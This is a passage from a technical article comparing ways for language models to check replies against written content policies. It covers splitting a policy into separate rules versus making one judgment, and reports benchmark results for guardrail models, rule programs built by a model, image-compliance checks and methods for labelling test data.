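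Isolation makes it harder to write rules that depend on each other. To apply B, the model must decide whether a dose of a prescription medicine is for a particular person, but it can't see A's definition of a prescription medicine, so the developer has to repeat the definition in B. The model also can't see exceptions written in other rules, so the developer has to put those in the combination logic. The method also requires control over the model's attention, which developers who rent a model through a company's website usually don't have.

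SingGuard can also check several rules in one ordinary prompt. Its fast mode answers immediately, while its slow mode first writes a judgment on every rule (hit, not hit or not applicable). When Bai and colleagues tested policies with added or removed rules, fast mode was 71.95% accurate and slow mode 74.15%. Across their tests, the average time per sample was 0.43 seconds in fast mode and 7.28 seconds in slow mode. A hybrid mode, which writes out its reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain, reached 73.83% accuracy and averaged 0.67 seconds.

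Even in slow mode, SingGuard caught only 57.0% of violations when a newly added rule banned something that its usual categories allowed. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, caught 38.0%. A company that adds a rule to a prompt can't assume that the model will enforce it, even if the model's developers trained it to follow new rules.

### The same policies, checked both ways

*SafePyramid*, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, compares joint and separate checking more directly. It has 1,000 conversations, averaging about 13 turns, each with three policies. A model has to list every rule the chatbot in the conversation broke.

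- **Level 0** tests single rules. Each policy has about 16, and none depends on another.
- **Level 1** tests dependencies between rules. It adds exceptions and conditions, which bring the average to about 29 rules.
- **Level 2** tests unfamiliar policy frameworks. It rewrites policies like those at level 1 using invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The average is 33 rules.

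About half of the level 0 rules are distractors, which are on the topic of the conversation but concern things the chatbot didn't do. In one conversation about location data, for example, a distractor forbids advising the user to publish exact coordinates, and the chatbot never gives that advice. Distractors caused surprisingly few mistakes, and the other rules often accounted for over 90% of a model's errors at level 0. One common mistake was to treat something the chatbot had quoted or denied as its own advice. For example, a health chatbot that wrote "some websites say to stop these tablets, but you shouldn't" could get a false yes on D.

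Zhang and colleagues tested ten leading general models available in mid-2026 with the whole policy in the prompt. The models found exactly the right set of broken rules in 39.2% to 58.1% of cases at level 0, 19.3% to 35.3% at level 1 and 3.5% to 13.7% at level 2. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest exact score at level 0, 58.1% compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did best on the study's main measure, which gives credit for near misses.

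They also tested GPT-5.5 and five guardrail models that accept custom policies on one rule at a time, then assembled each model's answers into a set. They ran both tests only on GPT-5.5 and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, and the table shows these three models' percentages of exact matches.

| Model | Level 0, joint | Level 0, separate | Level 1, joint | Level 1, separate | Level 2, joint | Level 2, separate |
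|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 46.5 | 2.0 | 42.3 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 37.5 | 2.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |

The models did better with separate checks at level 1, but they also had extra help. For each separate check, Zhang and colleagues organised the relevant parts of the policy in advance, so the model didn't have to search 29 rules for the exceptions that applied. A developer who splits a policy has to do that work and can make mistakes. The results therefore show how much a correct split can help, not the effect of splitting by itself.

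Level 0 is a fairer test because its rules don't depend on each other. Separate checks raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score by 7.9 points, barely changed the smaller one's and lowered GPT-5.5's by 6.2 points. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge more cases in the joint test, and Zhang and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so its two results cover slightly different cases. A strong model may not benefit from separate checks on a short list of independent rules, and may even do better when it can compare neighbouring rules.

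Exact scores also fall as a policy gets longer, even if the model judges each rule just as accurately. If errors are independent, GPT-5.5's score of 54.0% at level 0 means it judged about 96% of rules correctly. At that accuracy, it would get all 29 rules at level 1 right 33% of the time, close to its actual score of 35.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between these levels to exceptions and conditions, but the longer list of rules could explain all of the drop for GPT-5.5.

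This isn't true of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 2.0% at level 1, where the same calculation gives 18%. It seems to have had trouble with dependencies between rules. GPT-5.5 also scored lower at level 2 than length alone would explain, at 12.9% instead of 28%.

Exceptions caused the most errors at level 1 for most models. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, and missed evidence that it didn't apply. Rule C avoids this mistake because code answers it from the account record.

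Letting a model reason more can be an alternative to splitting a policy into rules. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, its score on their main measure changed little at level 0 but rose by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 points at level 2.

Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models set the gold labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those three models over 90% of the time, and the researchers removed the cases that the experts disputed. The cases they didn't review could still contain wrong labels, and one wrong label makes a perfect answer count as a failure.

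### Giving gpt-oss-safeguard a whole policy

The low joint scores for gpt-oss-safeguard are surprising because OpenAI trained the model to read policies. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content to check in the user message. The model writes its reasoning about the policy in one channel and its decision in another, in the format the developer specifies. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

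OpenAI wrote its guide to the model with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source safety tools. They recommend dividing the prompt into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. They also advise saying which rule takes priority when two conflict and avoiding words such as "usually".

The guide says that the model can apply more than one policy at once, but that adding policies causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". If there are several policies, it recommends shortening each to 300 to 600 tokens. It also says that the model can give reasonable answers with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens is best. The guide gives no measurements for these claims and tells developers to experiment.

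The chatbot's questions and short definitions would fit in 600 tokens, but its list of prescription medicines wouldn't. A developer could ask the model to name any medicine the reply gives a dose for, then use code to look up the name in the list. This would keep the prompt short and make the list easy to update.

OpenAI tested the model on several policies at once in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels for every policy in the prompt.

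| Model | Accuracy across all policies in the prompt |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The larger safeguard model beat GPT-5's reasoning version by 3.1 percentage points. It beat gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI built it from, by 13.8 points, which is better evidence that the extra training helped because those two models are the same size.

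A model can score 46.3% and still get most individual decisions right. If errors were independent, that score would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies in the prompt, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. It also didn't test the policies one at a time, so these results can't show how much accuracy the model loses by judging them together.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. The gpt-oss-safeguard models can also be slow and expensive to run. In some cases OpenAI shows users the content before its internal version has finished checking it, then steps in if the check finds a problem. That would be risky for the chest reply, because the man might read that he could wait and close the app before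 the check finished.

### Training a classifier from the rules

A team without labelled examples can use language models to make them. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026), in *PAM*, turned 17 rules into training data for a small moderation model. Their rules are broad ones, such as limiting medical advice or respecting a vegan diet, so each is closer to one of the chatbot's clauses than to a narrow question such as A. They describe seven steps:

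1. The developer splits the policy into separate rules.
2. A language model writes instructions for generating test questions about each rule. Some instructions mention the rule, while others approach it indirectly, for example by asking about traditional foods to test a rule on diet.
3. Several models follow these instructions to write questions that users might ask.
4. Another model corrects unclear questions and replaces placeholders such as "[country]".
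5. Models write compliant and violating answers. Fatehkia and colleagues used models without safety training for the violations, since ordinary models often refused.
6. A panel of three models scores each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), using a written scale for that rule. The average becomes the training label.
7. The developer trains a model on the results.

In step 6, a judge can mark a rule as not applicable, which counts as a 5 in training. The researchers also balanced the data so that extreme scores didn't dominate, and each rule's training set included examples generated for other rules.

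PAM-Probe, the version that worked best, adds a small output layer for each rule to a two-billion-parameter model. The model processes the question and answer once, and the output layers produce a vector, which is a list of scores with one for each rule. If the company trained PAM-Probe on the chatbot's three clauses, a reply might score 4.8 for doses, 1.6 for stopping medicines and 5.0 for emergencies. With a threshold of 3 for each clause, only the score for stopping medicines would count as a violation. The company could set a stricter threshold for emergencies without retraining the model.

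Fatehkia and colleagues tested PAM on answers that three human experts had scored, and compared it with models that read the policy at run time. The table gives F1 scores for the versions that make yes-or-no decisions without written reasoning. The gpt-oss-safeguard model is the 20-billion-parameter version.

| Policy | PAM-Probe | gpt-oss-safeguard | DynaGuard, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
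| Suitable for under-13s | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Respect for vegan diets | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Cultural alignment | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Limits on medical advice | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Seconds per query | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.49 |

PAM-Probe was about 100 times faster than gpt-oss-safeguard, partly because it is much smaller. A version of PAM that used the same base model as PAM-Probe but wrote out its reasoning took 0.05 seconds, so dropping the written reasoning made PAM-Probe about five times faster.

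PAM's accuracy advantage depends on the policy, and it had none on medical advice, the policy closest to the health chatbot's. On that policy, PAM-Probe's scores were off from the human average by 0.99 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The three models that scored PAM's training data may be part of the reason. Their average was off by 0.89 points on medical advice, although the best of them was off by 0.79. Generating more data wouldn't fix labels based on a mistaken reading of the policy.

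The experiments don't test whether separate outputs are more accurate than one overall judgment, because the comparison models also judged one policy at a time. They do suggest that care in generating data matters more than the amount. A simpler process, in which models wrote compliant and violating examples and scored them, gave worse results at every size tested, from 6,000 to 120,000 examples per rule.

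Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also use training data generated from written rules. Bai and colleagues generated some of SingGuard's training data from rules too, but to teach the model to check the current rules. They showed it the same content under several versions of a policy, adding exemptions or widening a ban, and changed the label to match. PAM instead learns one set of rules and needs no policy text afterwards.

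PAM therefore suits policies that rarely change. If the chatbot's clinicians decided that a referral to the prescriber must come before any advice to stop, a developer using separate prompts could edit E the same day. A developer using PAM would have to rescore the examples for the stopping clause, probably generate new ones with late referrals, and retrain. Because PAM trains its outputs together, the developer would also need to retest the other clauses.

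### Adding past decisions to the written rules

A prompt can also include labelled examples for the model to use as precedents. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this on social media posts. One replaced the written rules with examples, and the other used both.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. In one set of tests, they gave models different amounts of written policy, from a short description of each label to a full policy of 177 rules and about 3,000 words. In another, they gave models earlier moderation decisions to generalise from. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best selection of earlier decisions.

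Those scores are imprecise because only 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were unsafe. Gemini with the full policy found about 18 of them. Finding one more or one fewer would change recall by nearly four percentage points, so a difference of 0.01 in F1 doesn't show that either method is more accurate. But using examples made open-weight models more than six times slower, and roughly tripled both time and cost for the leading commercial models.

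Adding specific rules and exceptions to the label descriptions raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. With only the short descriptions, they had flagged too many. The full policy was far longer than the 600 tokens recommended for gpt-oss-safeguard, though the study didn't test that model. The extra length only modestly slowed Gemma 4, an open-weight model, which processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the label descriptions. For general models, the tokens saved by cutting useful definitions may not be worth the loss in performance.

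Majumdar and colleagues compared rules with examples, so their results don't show what happens when a model gets both. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested the combination on Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of writing text. For each post, they added the five most similar past posts to the prompt, along with moderators' decisions on them. Some of these tests used the rules of particular Reddit communities, and others used 41 categories from Facebook's hate-speech policy.

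If the model can choose only from rules that appeared in the five precedents, looking up past cases can seem to improve accuracy just by leaving fewer wrong answers to choose from. Mazzoni and Failla therefore gave the model the complete list of rules both with and without precedents. With the full list, precedents generally helped Jev pick the right rule. On tests without written rules, they also helped it separate harmful posts from harmless ones. Precedents helped Laya less consistently, often changing how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling which posts to flag.

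A developer testing precedents should therefore look at recall and false alarms together. If recall rises only because the model flags more of everything, lowering the flagging threshold would have the same effect without the longer prompt.

Precedents also go out of date when a rule changes. Suppose the health chatbot's store of past decisions includes the chest reply, which passed when F's list contained only "severe chest pain". After the clinicians add "new chest tightness on exertion", that reply breaks the emergency clause, but a search for similar cases would still return it labeled as compliant. The prompt would then contain a correct rule and a precedent that contradicts it, for the kind of case the clinicians changed the rule to catch. Whoever edits a rule has to relabel or remove the precedents that depend on it.

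## Rule programs built by a language model, compared with a single judgment

In the running example, people write the health chatbot's seven rules and its formula. A language model can also draft, test and revise the rules and the code that combines them. *SCOPE* (October 2026) describes a system that does this for conversations and records of agents' actions, and *GUARDEN* (September 2026) describes one for images. Both papers also report results for a single judgment on the same tests, so they provide some of the most direct evidence on when splitting a policy helps.

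### How SCOPE builds a program

Arnon Mazza and Elad Levi, who developed SCOPE at the company Plurai, call its output a program. The program contains rules for a language model to answer, short functions that extract or count things, and Python code that combines the results. The code can apply the same rule to each message in turn, or apply a rule only if an earlier answer makes it relevant.

The search starts with the undivided policy and between 39 and 103 examples that people have labelled.

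1. **Run the program.** In the first round, the program is a single rule, which is the whole policy applied to the whole input. The system records every question, the text it was about and the answer.
2. **Trace the failures.** For each wrong verdict, a strong model works backwards through the code to find which answers would have had to be different. It then decides whether a rule misstates its clause, or whether the code combined the answers wrongly or passed on the wrong text.
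3. **Revise.** Another call to the strong model rewords, splits, adds or removes rules, or rewrites the code. Each change must be based on something in the policy, not on a phrase that happened to appear in a failed example. If several rounds bring no improvement, the search goes back to the best program so far and tries a different approach.
4. **Generate counterexamples.** The strong model compares the revised program with the policy and writes new cases that the program will probably get wrong. Some target one rule, and others target the program as a whole.
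5. **Label them.** A "teacher" model reads the full policy and labels each new case without seeing the label that its writer intended. The case joins the examples only if the two labels agree.
6. **Repeat.** The search stops when the program gets 98% of the examples right, or after eight rounds. It returns the program that did best on the original human-labelled examples.

Suppose a program for the health chatbot has a version of D that covers stopping a medicine but not skipping doses. A reply that tells a diabetic to skip insulin would be a counterexample for that rule. If the code left out C, a reply that gives a confirmed nurse her patient's dose would be a counterexample for the whole program, because the program would wrongly flag it.

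One of Mazza and Levi's own counterexamples comes from a task called Coaching, in which the program audits an automated critic of fitness messages. The critic correctly rejected a two-sentence message for breaking a one-sentence limit, but wrongly described it as three statements joined by semicolons. The code confirmed that the message had too many sentences but never compared the critic's description with the message, so it accepted a partly invented criticism. Rewording a rule wouldn't have fixed this, because the code didn't apply any rule to that description.

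### Why a weak model answers the rules

Claude Opus 4.8 does the analysis, the rewriting and the labelling, but a much cheaper model answers the rules. The cheaper model runs with reasoning turned off, receives only one rule and the relevant text, and returns only a label.

If a strong model answered the rules' questions during the search, it might answer a vague or overloaded one correctly, and no error would prompt the search to fix it. The program could then fail when a company ran it on a cheap model. With a weak model, a question that is too hard causes visible errors, and the search rewords or splits it. The programs for GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the three models that Mazza and Levi used in searches, had the most rules. One of its programs for Coaching has five rules about the message's content, two functions that check the message's length, and two rules that check the critic's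 evidence.

### Results on four tasks

| Task | What the program decides | Examples | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Whether a critic judged a fitness message correctly, and for the right reasons | 174 | 71 |
| Escalation | Whether a customer-service agent transferred the user to a person exactly when it should have | 371 | 286 |
| Plan | Whether a research agent's plan meets three requirements | 163 | 81 |
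| Tile-match | Which tiles on a financial dashboard the user is referring to | 163 | 124 |

Mazza and Levi built this benchmark themselves. They adapted real cases for Coaching and Tile-match, and added their own examples to existing datasets for the other two tasks. All four have complicated rules, but none is mainly about harmful content.

They ran the search three times for each task and tested each program three times. The table gives average scores with GPT-5.4 nano. The score is the share of correct verdicts, except on Tile-match, where it is the number of tiles in both the program's output and the gold label, divided by the number in either.

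| Method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting (a single judgment) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GEPA (rewrites the prompt) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| MIPROv2 (rewrites the prompt and adds examples) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CheckEval (counts yes answers) | – | 0.58 | 0.54 | – |
| RLIE (learns rules and weights from examples) | – | 0.58 | 0.73 | – |
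| AFlow (searches for any program that calls a model) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Direct prompting was a weak baseline. Its single judgment scored 0.56 on Escalation, where answering "True" every time would score 0.51. The better of the two rewritten prompts on each task is a fairer baseline, and it averages 0.63. SCOPE averages 0.83, so splitting the policy added about 20 points to what a developer could get by improving the prompt.

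AFlow beat SCOPE on Escalation, both with this model and with the stronger GPT-5.4 mini (0.92 against 0.89). AFlow had an advantage because it could write instructions for the model to reason before answering, which the other methods didn't allow. On Coaching, SCOPE led AFlow by one or two of the 71 test examples. SCOPE's results also varied less between searches, with standard deviations of 0.02 on Plan and 0.03 on Tile-match, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for AFlow.

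CheckEval did about as well as direct prompting on Escalation and slightly worse on Plan. Counting yeses fails on the Escalation policy for the same reason it fails on the health chatbot's policy. An agent should transfer the user when a transfer is warranted, and not otherwise. Asking "Was a transfer warranted?" and "Did the agent transfer the user?" gives two yeses or two noes for correct behaviour, and one yes for a mistake. No weighting of the two answers separates correct behaviour from mistakes, but one line of code can, by testing whether the answers are equal. CheckEval could ask one question about the whole decision, but then the weak model has to combine the conditions itself.

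Checklists sometimes help, even on these tasks. CheckEval scored 0.82 on Plan with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 0.65 for direct prompting. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists improve automatic evaluation in some cases but not others.

### What the counterexamples add

Mazza and Levi measured the effect of the counterexamples by running five searches per task with them and five without. With GPT-5.4 nano, counterexamples raised the average from 0.783 to 0.839 on Coaching, from 0.813 to 0.865 on Plan and from 0.744 to 0.782 on Tile-match. They made no difference on Escalation. The three gains were statistically significant on a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, but only the gain on Plan would be significant on a two-sided test.

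Even without counterexamples, SCOPE did much better than direct prompting on every task, so most of its advantage came from splitting and revising the policy using the human-labelled examples.

Mazza and Levi acknowledge that SCOPE depends on the teacher's interpretation of the policy. The counterexamples depend on it too, because Claude Opus 4.8 both writes and labels them. A mistake that it makes consistently could therefore pass the agreement test.

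In one case from Escalation, the label depends on how the teacher reads the policy. The policy says that an agent should transfer a user who raises the same unresolved request three times, but a message doesn't count if it adds information that changes the situation. A user asks for a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived. He then reports that the tracking page shows someone signed for it, and asks for the refund again. After checking with everyone at his address, he asks once more. Under the gold label, the second message counts as new information, so the agent was right not to transfer him. A customer-service manager could reasonably say that he had asked for the same refund three times. Once the case joins the examples, the search may revise the rule to fit the teacher's reading.

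Ordinary code can catch some errors without a teacher. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules for blocking an agent's tool calls. A language model proposes the rules, and code then checks their structure. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. In an earlier version, some rules were backwards and blocked the permitted case. This stopped when the developers restricted the model to rules of the form "block when" followed by a condition. But structural checks can't settle questions about a policy's meaning, such as whether the blender customer had asked twice or three times.

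### Whether the verdict stays the same

A guardrail that gives different verdicts on the same reply is hard to test and defend to users. Mazza and Levi ran Tile-match five times with four models and counted the examples on which the answer changed at least once. The answer changed on 5–7% of examples for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which ran a SCOPE program with reasoning turned off. It changed on 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two reasoning models that had the undivided policy.

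One pair of models had a split policy and the other used reasoning. Mazza and Levi also ran the first pair on the undivided policy with reasoning turned off, but they report only the accuracy of those runs, not how often the answers changed, so the stability figures can't separate the two effects. The effect of reasoning is hard to guess, because in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing written explanations made weaker models less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly.

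Tile-match is also an unusually hard test of stability, because one example can require several decisions and a change in any of them counts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models on a simpler task, choosing the better of two replies. On one of its two benchmarks, single runs matched the majority verdict 98.9% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 96.5% for GPT-5.4. If runs deviated independently, about 5% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4 would change at least once in five runs.

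A language model's verdicts can vary between runs even when developers set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of replies ten times at temperature zero, and its verdicts varied on ten of the pairs. At temperature 1, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between questions.

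Rewording or reordering a policy can also change a single judgment, even if the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found this for all four models it tested, including on clear-cut cases. One judge gave the same verdict in four runs, then reversed it when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. The policy's order can't affect a check in the same way if the check sees only one rule, but the rule's wording still matters.

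A stable verdict can still be wrong. DeepSeek scored 0.89 on Tile-match, and too few of its answers changed between runs to account for all the lost points, so it must have repeated some errors in every run. A developer can trace an error that recurs, but can't remove it by asking the model five times and taking a majority vote.

### How GUARDEN checks images

In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) split up rules taken from food-safety, building, social-media and advertising codes. Their system, GUARDEN, doesn't need labelled examples for this because one model proposes each split and another compares it with the text of the rule.

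The first model, the decomposer, breaks a rule into two or more parts joined by "and" or "or", or puts "not" in front of an exception. The second, the verifier, outputs a score for the split, a description of any faults, and a decision on whether the text is already simple enough to leave alone. The decomposer revises the split until it gets the maximum score or the score stops improving, and GUARDEN keeps the best version. It then splits each part in the same way, producing a tree of propositions whose lowest level contains only simple claims about an image. Each claim describes either the state of an object, such as "the bin is overflowing", or a relation between two objects, such as "the box is inside the corridor".

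To check an image, a vision-language model lists the objects that the claims require. Other software detects them, reads any text and estimates how far away things are. If the detector's confidence for an object is low, the model suggests other words to search for. Fixed rules about position and distance determine whether relations such as "inside" hold, and code then evaluates the tree from the bottom up to reach a verdict.

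One example is a New York rule that nothing may narrow an escape route. Part of the rule's tree checks whether there is an obstruction, whether it is inside the corridor, and whether it is not a permitted projection. In the test image, an air conditioner sticks out of a window into a corridor. The detector's box for the air conditioner lies entirely inside the corridor, and the air conditioner isn't a permitted projection, so all three conditions hold and the image shows a violation.

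### GUARDEN against undivided rules

Kim and colleagues tested GUARDEN with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. The table gives F1 for GUARDEN, three alternatives and two versions of GUARDEN with parts removed. ETA judges each rule as a whole, after filtering out those clearly irrelevant to the image. When the answer is uncertain, it chooses the best of five. CLUE splits rules into a flat list of preconditions.

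| Method | Food | Construction | Social media | Advertising | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| CLUE | 71.7 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.5 |
| ETA | 82.6 | 83.6 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 68.9 |
| GUARDEN | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| GUARDEN, with the model judging each claim from the raw image | 75.9 | 80.5 | 64.7 | 53.4 | 68.6 |
| GUARDEN without the verifier | 74.6 | 62.2 | 46.3 | 45.1 | 57.1 |

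GUARDEN's average is 26.8 points above direct prompting but only 9.8 above ETA, which, like direct prompting, does not split rules. When Gemma judged each claim from the raw image, without the detected objects, GUARDEN did about as well as ETA. The tree alone was therefore no better than a careful judgment of the whole rule, and GUARDEN's lead depended on combining the tree with the detectors.

Without the verifier, GUARDEN did worse than direct prompting on construction and advertising, so splitting a policy badly can be worse than not splitting it. When Kim and colleagues examined errors in the advertising trees, 86% involved claims with vague words such as "large" or "many". Missing conditions were rarer, but the tree for undisclosed advertising lacked just one and scored an F1 of 1.3. When they added the condition, the score rose to 100.

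Better models and more training also narrow the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best of the eight larger or commercial models that judged the rules directly, with an average of 66.6. Kim and colleagues also trained Gemma to judge whole rules on food and construction, the two areas with enough data. On a separate set of test images, the trained Gemma scored 81.2 on food and 89.1 on construction, compared with 88.7 and 91.1 for GUARDEN with an untrained Gemma.

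GUARDEN was much less likely than direct prompting to flag an image under the wrong rule. Kim and colleagues took 434 images that broke one of Meta's rules, paired each with all 16 top-level rules in the test, and counted violations reported under rules that didn't apply. GUARDEN reduced these false reports from 12.1% of pairs to 2.0%, and from 52.8% to 7.8% for the rule on dangerous organisations. Direct prompting seems to have treated a hate symbol or a protest as evidence of almost any violation, even though it missed most of the real violations.

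On violent and graphic content, splitting raised spurious violations from 2.8% to 8.2%. Kim and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps it is because an image is graphic by its overall impression, while a claim such as "blood is visible" is true of many images that aren't graphic. A health policy's rule against frightening users could have the same problem, since a reply can alarm someone without containing any particular alarming statement.

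Kim and colleagues built their own benchmark, SafetyVisionBench, which may favour GUARDEN. Image generators made the pictures, mostly from descriptions in real enforcement records. In three of the four areas, the safe images are copies of unsafe ones with the offending object or detail changed, which suits a system that looks for particular objects. On an outside test set from LlavaGuard, GUARDEN scored 71.1, CLUE 70.8 and direct prompting 57.7. The categories in that set have few conditions to combine, so GUARDEN's tree improved little on CLUE's list. Both methods still beat direct prompting by about 13 points.

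GUARDEN takes an estimated 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image. That may be acceptable for reviewing adverts before publication, but it is slow for a live chat.

### Splitting the answer instead of the policy

Some systems split the text under review into claims and check each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this on a different problem, deciding whether a reference text fully supports an answer. Zhang used one prompt to have the model split the answer into claims, another to have it split the reference, and a third to have it judge the whole answer using a list of criteria. Each prompt used a single call.

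On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, the incomplete answers left out half of the reference's points. Splitting the answer into claims was 7 to 16 points less accurate than judging it whole. Checking each claim in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Splitting the reference does reveal it, and was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than judging the answer whole. On a dataset of common misconceptions, where the errors were false statements, splitting the answer did at least as well as judging it whole.

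The comparison also depends on the labels. Zhang constructed most of them automatically, counting any omission as a fault. On 60 examples that a person labelled less strictly, splitting the answer did slightly better than judging it whole. The criteria for judging the whole answer also mentioned completeness, while the main prompt for splitting it did not.

The chest reply shows why this matters for the health chatbot. Chest tightness often comes from muscle strain or acid reflux, so a model that checked the reply claim by claim might pass most of it. The danger is that the reply doesn't send the man to emergency services. Rule G detects that omission because the rule comes from the policy, which specifies what a reply must contain.

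*Thomson* (2026) reports a similar benefit in law. Its developers split each reference answer into separate criteria and found much closer agreement with four legal experts than when a model gave one overall score. They were evaluating their own method, and they measured the quality of legal answers, not compliance with a policy.

### When to leave a policy whole

Splitting a policy helps less as the model gets stronger. On average, SCOPE beat the better rewritten prompt by 20 points with GPT-5.4 nano but by only 3 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Coaching, the search with Gemini 3.5 Flash returned a single rule. Rewording the undivided policy had raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.93, and no split tested in the search did better.

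Mazza and Levi developed the programs with GPT-5.4 nano and also ran them on five open-weight models. They compared the results with those of two reasoning models that were given the undivided policy. The table includes the two best open-weight models.

| Model and method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, undivided policy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, undivided policy | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
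| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, SCOPE program | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B, SCOPE program | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The reasoning models were clearly better on Coaching and slightly ahead on Plan, though the 3-point gap on Plan is only two or three examples. The programs did better on Tile-match, and results on Escalation were mixed. Even without reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored 0.90 on Plan with the undivided policy, 4 points more than with the program.

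The programs' main advantage over the reasoning models is cost. Mazza and Levi estimate that running a program on a cheap model costs 9 to 47 times less than giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the undivided policy. That estimate excludes the cost of the search, which makes many calls to an expensive model. A company that checks millions of replies would soon recover that cost, but one that checks a few hundred a week might not.

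A company with a short policy, modest traffic and access to a strong reasoning model should therefore first try a single judgment with a carefully written prompt. Splitting the policy into rules is more attractive if a cheap model has to check content, if the policy depends on counts or exceptions, or if someone has to explain each verdict.

The developer could also use more than one question but fewer than seven. The health chatbot's dose clause depends on the account record, so code has to combine at least two answers whatever model the company uses. The developer could start with one question for each of the three clauses plus the account lookup, and split a clause only when labelled replies show that the model often gets it wrong. Testing whether a split helps takes more than a few dozen replies. With 80 test replies, a 3-point improvement amounts to only two or three verdicts, too few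 to justify a more complicated program.

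## Testing each rule against human judgment

The health chatbot's rules are useful only if the checks answer them as a careful person would. To find out, a developer needs replies that people have labelled, and a careless test can make a poor check look good. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. The developer samples replies at random from ordinary traffic and adds a separate set of hard cases.
2. At least two people answer each rule for every reply, without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's.
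3. The developer measures how often they agree.
4. The labellers, or an expert, settle the disputes, and the settled answers become the gold labels.
5. The developer compares the classifier with the gold labels on replies that nobody used to write or tune the rules.

### Choosing and labelling the replies

Random replies show how the classifier behaves in ordinary use, but few of them test any one rule. If 5% of replies advise stopping a medicine, a random sample of 400 has about 20 in which the answer to D is yes, and most of those may mention the prescriber. To find harder cases, the developer can search for words such as "stop" and "skip", write pairs of replies that differ in one detail, or collect replies on which two models disagree. Some cases must come from replies the current classifier passed, because a sample of flagged replies contains no misses and can't be used to measure recall.

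The developer should report results for the two sets separately or weight them to match real traffic. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Cisco researchers Berlin and Swanda (2026) took 200 suspicious conversations and 1,000 that looked harmless for each category of harm, then weighted the results by how common the category was in production (0.88% for harassment).

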